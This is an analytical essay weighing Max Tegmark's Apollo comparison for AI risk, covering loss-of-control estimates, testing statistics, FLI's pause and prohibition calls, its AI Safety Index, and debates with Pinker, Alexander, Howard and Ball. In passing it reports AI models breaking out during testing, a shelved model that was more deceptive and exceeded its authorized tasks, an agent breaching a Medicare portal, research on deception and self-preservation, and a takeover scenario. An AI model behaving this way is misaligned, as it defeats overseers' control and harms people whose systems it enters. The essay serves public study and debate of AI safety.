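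**Expert opinion.** Engels and colleagues note that LeCun considers the probability of losing control of AI negligible, that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put it at 10 to 20 percent, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, regards loss of control as the default outcome. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people discovered in September 2026 that AI researchers routinely exchange such estimates. The estimates may be sincere, but averaging them would not produce a measurement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which also found no agreement among experts, proposed estimating how likely each promising method of control is to succeed.

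Engels and colleagues used games to test how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. For one fixed gap in ability, the estimated chance of successful supervision ranged from 9.4 percent to 51.7 percent, depending on the game. They describe this as a first small step and say that estimating the Compton constant would require more realistic tests.

Tests can reveal danger much more easily than they can establish safety. If an AI escapes in one test out of twenty, its developer can't claim a risk of one in a million. But by a standard rule in statistics, *n* independent tests without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To match the 3 in 100,000 attributed to Compton, a company would need about 100,000 tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the AI would have to behave the same way in both.

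The existing evidence is weakest on that last condition. Uuk and colleagues, three of whom list Tegmark's Future of Life Institute as an affiliation, graded 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", a phrase they stress describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to the real world. They add that fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities might be irresponsible to run. Their evidence covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it may well understate what newer models can do.

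Sienicki and Sienicki sketch a route to extinction with six transitions: an AI failure has real-world effects, these spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, a catastrophe for civilization follows, recovery fails, and the result is permanent. They give no probabilities and say that theirs is not a true FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis). If someone did add probabilities, differences in judgment about each transition would greatly change the result. If each transition has a 50 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. Two sensible people could easily disagree by that much, and an estimate of the total risk would also have to include other routes to extinction.

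A company could probably calculate how often its safeguards fail under stated conditions, and publishing that rate would be useful. But no one can yet give a single trustworthy figure for the probability of losing control of a superintelligence. The physicists at Los Alamos trusted their result because they understood the reaction. Without a similar understanding of superintelligence, a percentage would mostly be opinion.

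### Icebergs, O-rings and the Year 2000

Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition*, from March 2024, makes the plainest form of the objection, that being able to imagine a terrible event doesn't mean it will happen. Logically, this is unanswerable. The article ran with a photograph of Tegmark on stage at TED in 2018, where he made his best-known Apollo comparison.

In *Fear Is Not an Argument*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2026) calls the claim that AI might soon kill everyone "vague and unfalsifiable". He also mentions the Year 2000 bug, which arose because software stored years as two digits. The bug is an awkward precedent for both sides, because when little went wrong, some people concluded that the fear had been exaggerated and others that the repairs had worked. Programmers also knew the bug's mechanism and date, and could find the faulty code and test their repairs,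 whereas AI risk has no comparable date or piece of code to fix.

"Unfalsifiable" is too strong, however. Nobody can disprove that AI might one day kill us, but people can test the claims used to support that statement, and the results don't always favor the pessimists. Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence leaned slightly against one of their eight properties, situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself.

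The philosopher Huw Price had already given the best general reply to Quillette's point when he answered a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His examples are the captain who doesn't slow down despite warnings of icebergs and the managers who launched Challenger despite warnings about its O-rings. Emergency rooms follow the same principle when they admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, to miss as few real ones as possible. People who dismiss the danger from AI therefore need to be very sure they are right, and Price doubts that they can be when leading scientists in the field disagree with them.

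This is right about what deserves a check, but Price's examples favor his case a little. The ship's captain knew there was ice nearby, and NASA had the eroded seals to examine. He concedes that the Challenger engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has designed an AGI.

He also suggests a very crude ceiling for the acceptable risk from AI of roughly 1 in 10 million, about the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. It isn't clear what would count as a flight for AI. One in 10 million for each new model is a very different standard from one in 10 million for each day that millions of copies are running.

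The larger limit on Price's principle is that it only covers when to look for a danger, and looking takes little effort. Stopping or greatly delaying a technology sacrifices far more than the few hours lost by slowing a ship, so it takes a larger risk to justify.

### Fifty years of risk

Suppose that an unrecoverable accident has the same chance *p* of happening in every year. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, a formula that Engels and colleagues also use for repeated attempts to keep a superintelligence under control. Over 50 years, small differences in *p* add up:

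| Chance of an unrecoverable accident each year | Chance of getting through 50 years | Time until an accident is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 95% | 690 years |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 6,900 years |
| 0.001% | 99.95% | 69,000 years |

A constant yearly chance is a simplification. The danger might peak when the first superhuman systems appear and then fall, or it might grow as more companies build them.

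Some people in the field give estimates near the top of the table. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, or a little over 1 percent a year. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports the estimate but is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. The limit for core damage in American reactors corresponds to the third row, and a country can recover from a damaged core.

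If the risk is 1 percent a year, even very expensive prevention is easy to defend. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car, an offer any sane passenger would refuse.

The decision is harder if the risk is 0.001 percent a year. If the accident would kill all eight billion people, the expected toll is 80,000 lives a year. That justifies a good deal of research and testing, but it might not justify holding back a technology that could save more lives than that.

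Unlike the passenger in Häggström's taxi, people deciding about AI don't know the odds. The moon landing doesn't show which row of the table AI belongs in. The case for costly prevention depends on those odds, and the evidence for them has to come from studying AI.

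## Are Tegmark's proposals and campaigns safety engineering?

In 2017, when Tegmark began answering critics with the moon landing, he was not asking anyone to stop building AI. He told GeekWire that there were two ways to win the race between AI's growing power and people's wisdom in managing it. One was to slow AI down, which he thought "both unrealistic and perhaps undesirable", and the other was to speed up safety research. He said on PRI that stopping technology was impossible, and he told Vice that stopping it would be a "suicide recipe", because without better technology an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually wipe humanity out.

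In comments to Vice, he also called for funding AI safety research, negotiating a treaty limiting lethal autonomous weapons, and making sure that the wealth from automation leaves everybody better off. The research is safety engineering by almost any definition. Tegmark has since used the same defense for much larger demands.

### From more research to a ban

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared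 safety protocols, with independent auditors, to ensure that new systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they did not want to pause AI development in general. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

The institute's October 2025 statement was much shorter and went further. It called for an open-ended prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably.

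In 2026 Tegmark makes a milder demand, that independent experts test AI systems before companies release them. He complains that sandwich shops face stricter checks. A health inspector can stop a shop from opening, but an AI company mostly decides for itself when its product is ready.

Tegmark has clearly changed his mind about slowing AI. He once thought it unrealistic to slow the growth of AI's power, which the 2023 pause would have done. He has arguably never turned against technology as a whole, and the weapons treaty on his 2017 list shows that he already supported some prohibitions. The change isn't dishonest. In 2017 he guessed that some safety questions might take 30 years to answer, and GPT-4 arrived less than six years later. If he thought safety research was falling behind, he could reasonably try to slow AI instead. He does need a new justification for this, though, because a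 pause requires a far greater sacrifice than a research grant.

### Holding the launch

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months. An agency that waits until it has fixed its spacecraft is not hostile to spaceflight, and in many dangerous industries the builder has to show that a machine is safe before anyone may use it. On this reading, the 2025 statement only delays superintelligence until someone has done the safety work.

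Stopping just before launch may also be too late. The AI breakouts that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during testing, before any release, so an inspection at release would not have prevented them. This is a weakness in Tegmark's mildest demand, and it supports his stronger ones, which apply while companies are still building or training a system.

But NASA was holding the launch of its own rocket and had no say over Soviet ones. A worldwide ban on moon missions would not have counted as a result of failure analysis. A prohibition on superintelligence binds companies and countries that disagree about the danger, and engineering can't supply the authority for that. The details of the demands didn't come from a hazard analysis either. The length of the pause, six months, is a round number, and "more powerful than GPT-4" refers to a product rather than a way of causing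 harm. Engineers also can't test for public buy-in, though it may be an excellent condition, since everyone would share the risk.

AI companies have recently begun to endorse restraint themselves. Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, noted in September that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written in favor of pacing frontier AI and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had complained in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that the companies' calls for an optional pause were "heavily conditioned". Each company would stop only if its well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped too. The proposals also did not specify what would trigger or end a pause, or who would adjudicate.

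Those questions are worth asking about the institute's own proposals. The 2025 statement needs no trigger because its prohibition would apply from the start, and it specifies what would lift the prohibition. But it doesn't name anyone to decide when a scientific consensus is broad enough. That matters a great deal because some leading researchers consider the danger negligible and others expect disaster by default. The 2023 letter did slightly better by calling for independent auditors, but it didn't specify who would appoint them.

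It is good engineering to refuse to launch an unproven machine, but forcing everyone else to refuse requires law. Sensible rules often combine engineering and law, as when a regulator sets a limit for core damage and can shut down a reactor that exceeds it. Calling a ban political is therefore not a criticism of it. But Tegmark can't substitute the Apollo comparison for the political argument about who decides, who pays and how large the risk has to be.

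### What the profession would ask for

An engineer reviewing a dangerous machine would want at least a defined system, an analysis of its hazards, criteria for accepting it and someone with the power to stop it. FLI's index shows in some detail how far AI companies had got with these by the summer of 2026. A panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

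The Future of Life Institute is not neutral in grading the companies. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's politics. The panel also includes Stuart Russell, who wrote the 2015 reply to ITIF with Tegmark. But much of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents and survey answers, and the statement is only one of ten indicators in its category. The specific findings are probably more useful than the letter grades.

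**A defined system.** Analysts need to know what the system is, who will use it and where. Anthropic publishes the behavior it intends for its models and the standing instructions it gives them, but the models may not behave as intended. The released product is also only part of the system, because companies use new models internally first. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use. It said that outsiders had finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". If the model had been dangerous in the hands of OpenAI's own staff, those tests would have come too late to prevent the harm.

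**Hazard analysis**

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published no safety framework. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm. One reviewer criticized the companies' "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and said they didn't explain how they chose which risks to study.

Anthropic has published a risk report that is closer to what an engineer would recognize as safety engineering. In it, the company argues that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined that argument in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards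 or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, someone has to reassess the risk each time the models become more capable.

Still, a company wrote down its reasoning and outsiders with some access to the evidence criticized it, which is how a hazard analysis should work.

The danger thresholds that serve as the companies' acceptance criteria are rarely quantitative, so outsiders can't easily tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. According to the panel, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their systems came close to a danger line, and some now make their response depend on what competitors do. This is a strange safety criterion, because an unsafe design remains unsafe when a rival ships something worse. The companies might reply,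 perhaps correctly, that pausing alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful, but that argument is about competition and doesn't make their own systems any safer.

**Someone with the power to stop**

The panel found that OpenAI's leadership could override its Safety Advisory Group, and that outsiders could not tell which body within Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment, and xAI has not defined who makes these decisions.

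A few months later, OpenAI did shelve a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

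This is probably the closest match to Tegmark's account of Apollo in the recent record. OpenAI had a standard, tested the model against it and gave up a release when the model failed. The decision shows that a company can hold a launch despite strong commercial reasons to go ahead. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself, so the case doesn't establish that the standard was strict enough or that OpenAI would do the same next time. A company may also keep using a model internally after holding back its release.

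AI developers therefore meet the profession's requirements in part, and unevenly. The panel gave its worst grades for existential safety, meaning preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company got more than a D+ in that category. These gaps support Tegmark's demand for independent testing quite strongly, but they don't show that only a prohibition would close them.

The sandwich shop comparison also makes the job sound easier than it is. A health inspector has a list of things to check, such as refrigerator temperatures and signs of rats, and knows roughly what results are acceptable. AI inspectors would have to work out much of the list first. They would also need to be independent of the companies they inspect. The panel found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of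 their outside testers.

### Reviews and public warnings

An engineering review is specific, usually private, and addressed to people who can change the design, while Tegmark addresses his warnings to the public. When the index came out, he said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). A hazard report would specify the danger and include the evidence for it.

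There are still good reasons to go public. The Challenger engineers raised their concerns through the proper channels, and managers overruled them. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a policy for protecting whistleblowers. When the people in charge have strong reasons not to listen, outside pressure may be the only way to get a review, though it can't replace one.

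The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker accepts safety engineering but rejects the warnings. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he described AI as a technology like any other, which people develop incrementally, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. He pointed out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents had fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century. He thought prophets of AI doom write as if engineers will one day "hand total control of the physical world to untested machines".

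Pinker made the complaint more sharply that year in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019). He wrote that Russell and others imagine an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announce that it must have safeguards. He added that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard.

Pinker agrees that engineers should think about failures, but he thinks they already do and that public alarm therefore adds nothing. This is a better objection than the charge of Luddism, and the Apollo comparison doesn't answer it.

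Pinker's account of how technology became safer, however, weakens his argument. He says that governments and engineers used "feedback from accident statistics", which is the reactive safety that Tegmark thinks AI may not allow. Pinker's confidence that companies test before use also looks too generous after a summer in which AI models broke out of their tests. And his remedy for an all-powerful, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" was "Don't build one", which is close to what the 2025 statement demands.

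The argument resumed in September 2026, when the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, including one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, since any system is good at some problems and bad at others and has to learn about the world by observing it. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a convincing reason to think progress will stop just short of the human level. He also went through Pinker's record. In 2022, Pinker had doubted that larger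 models would get past simple mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do that sum.

Alexander has the stronger argument here. Pinker's 2019 essay described AI systems as idiot savants confined to narrow, well-defined problems, and that description is now badly out of date. But Alexander's point is about capability, so it gives a reason to examine the danger but doesn't show that people will fail to control it, much as a bigger rocket engine is more dangerous but won't necessarily explode.

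Pinker published his long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), on 23 November. In the subtitle, he promises to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". He opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one version of it, an AI wins people's trust, fills the prairies with factories and solar panels, and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He also jokes that 2027, which the forecasters had called the most likely year, was only about six weeks away. That is a little unfair, since the passage he quotes puts the killing three years later.

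The distinction between safety and doom is still useful. A story like this follows a single chain of events to the end, and its detail can make it feel more likely than it is. Safety reviewers would consider many possible failures, most of them dull, and work out what to change about each. Pinker has long complained that anyone can invent a catastrophe without asking how likely it is, in what he calls "the probability-free zone of our imaginations". Scenarios can still help at the start of a review by suggesting failures that nobody had listed.

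Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review in the novelist's voice, observes that both consider AI dangerous, both want regulation and neither wants to ban it. Pinker's safeguards include liability and payment for harm. Alexander wants limits on computing power, and he sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research fails. They disagree about how likely the catastrophe is, and Pinker dismisses Alexander's percentages as "moods with decimal points". Liability suits Pinker's view of the risk because it works well for accidents with survivors who can sue, though it would be useless for an accident that killed everyone.

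### Does alarm make the work harder?

Howard, a philosopher at Notre Dame, argued in *Apocalyptomania* that warnings can damage the cause they are meant to serve. He agreed that people should develop AI prudently but thought that "alarmist pronouncements" made this harder. He was writing about Musk rather than Tegmark. Musk had told America's governors in 2017 that AI was an existential risk.

One of his reasons is mathematical. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability of it above zero makes the expected loss infinite, and no benefit can outweigh that. But every innovation carries some minute chance of an unimagined catastrophe, so the same reasoning would forbid all innovation.

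Howard is right about infinity, but Tegmark's argument doesn't need an infinite loss. Suppose the loss is eight billion lives. A one in a trillion chance of that is 0.008 expected deaths, a risk almost any useful invention would justify. A one in a thousand chance is eight million expected deaths, so the size of the probability matters, as it should. Howard's worry applies again if one also counts everyone who might live in the future, because the loss can then be so large that even absurdly small probabilities dominate the calculation.

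His other reason is that fear of an apocalypse distracts people from autonomous weapons, predictive policing, unemployment and surveillance. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, makes a similar complaint about the AI companies. After an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal, he argued that the real danger was mundane and that the companies' fixation on a "coming machine god" was making it worse. This can happen because attention is limited, but it doesn't have to. Tegmark's 2017 list included autonomous weapons and the effects of automation alongside safety research, and his institute's index has nine indicators for current harms and four for existential safety. Some precautions also reduce both kinds of risk, since an agent that can't get into a Medicare portal is also a little less able to do something worse.

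Howard's predictions about the technology have held up less well than the rest of his case. He wrote that nobody was trying to build a universal AI, because the market wanted specialized systems, but several of the world's most valuable companies are now trying to build one.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He ends by comparing the industry to the fox in the fable of Chicken Little, who offers shelter to animals panicking about the falling sky and then eats them. The alarm that autumn began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked where such claims come from. In his view, the companies have cultivated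 a myth of super-smart men whose work is beyond ordinary people, and the danger is part of the myth because only a work of genius could be so dangerous.

Ball has a point that a company flatters its product by calling it powerful enough to end the world, and that reporters tend to treat insiders as the only experts. His argument is weaker as an account of where the fear started. Turing and Wiener worried about superhuman machines long before there was an AI industry, and two of Ball's own examples, Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, didn't work for AI companies. Tegmark doesn't either, though Musk, who later founded xAI, gave FLI $10 million in 2015. The index shows no sign of favoritism toward xAI, which got an F.

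Johnston (2026), by contrast, argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the claim that AI warnings are a paid influence campaign, because they want AI left unregulated. He grants that well-funded groups are also pushing the warnings. Both accounts could be true, since different companies want different things. Suspicion about motives is a reason to have a claim checked by someone with no stake in it, so Ball's suspicion supports Tegmark's call for independent testing.

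Tegmark has given two replies to the complaint that warnings do harm. One, which he gave to VentureBeat in 2018, is that complacency is the greater threat. That answers people who don't want to plan at all, but not Pinker or Howard, who both want precautions but object to the alarm.

Tegmark concedes more in his other reply. In the Vice interview, he said he had wanted *Life 3.0* to be optimistic because people who hear only about the downsides "get paralyzed by fear" and society becomes polarized. He said that an exciting picture of the future, with cures for diseases and sustainable energy, would help people work together. This is close to what Howard says about alarm. It is sensible advice for anyone who wants the public to support safety work, but the image of companies sprinting toward a cliff is at odds with it.
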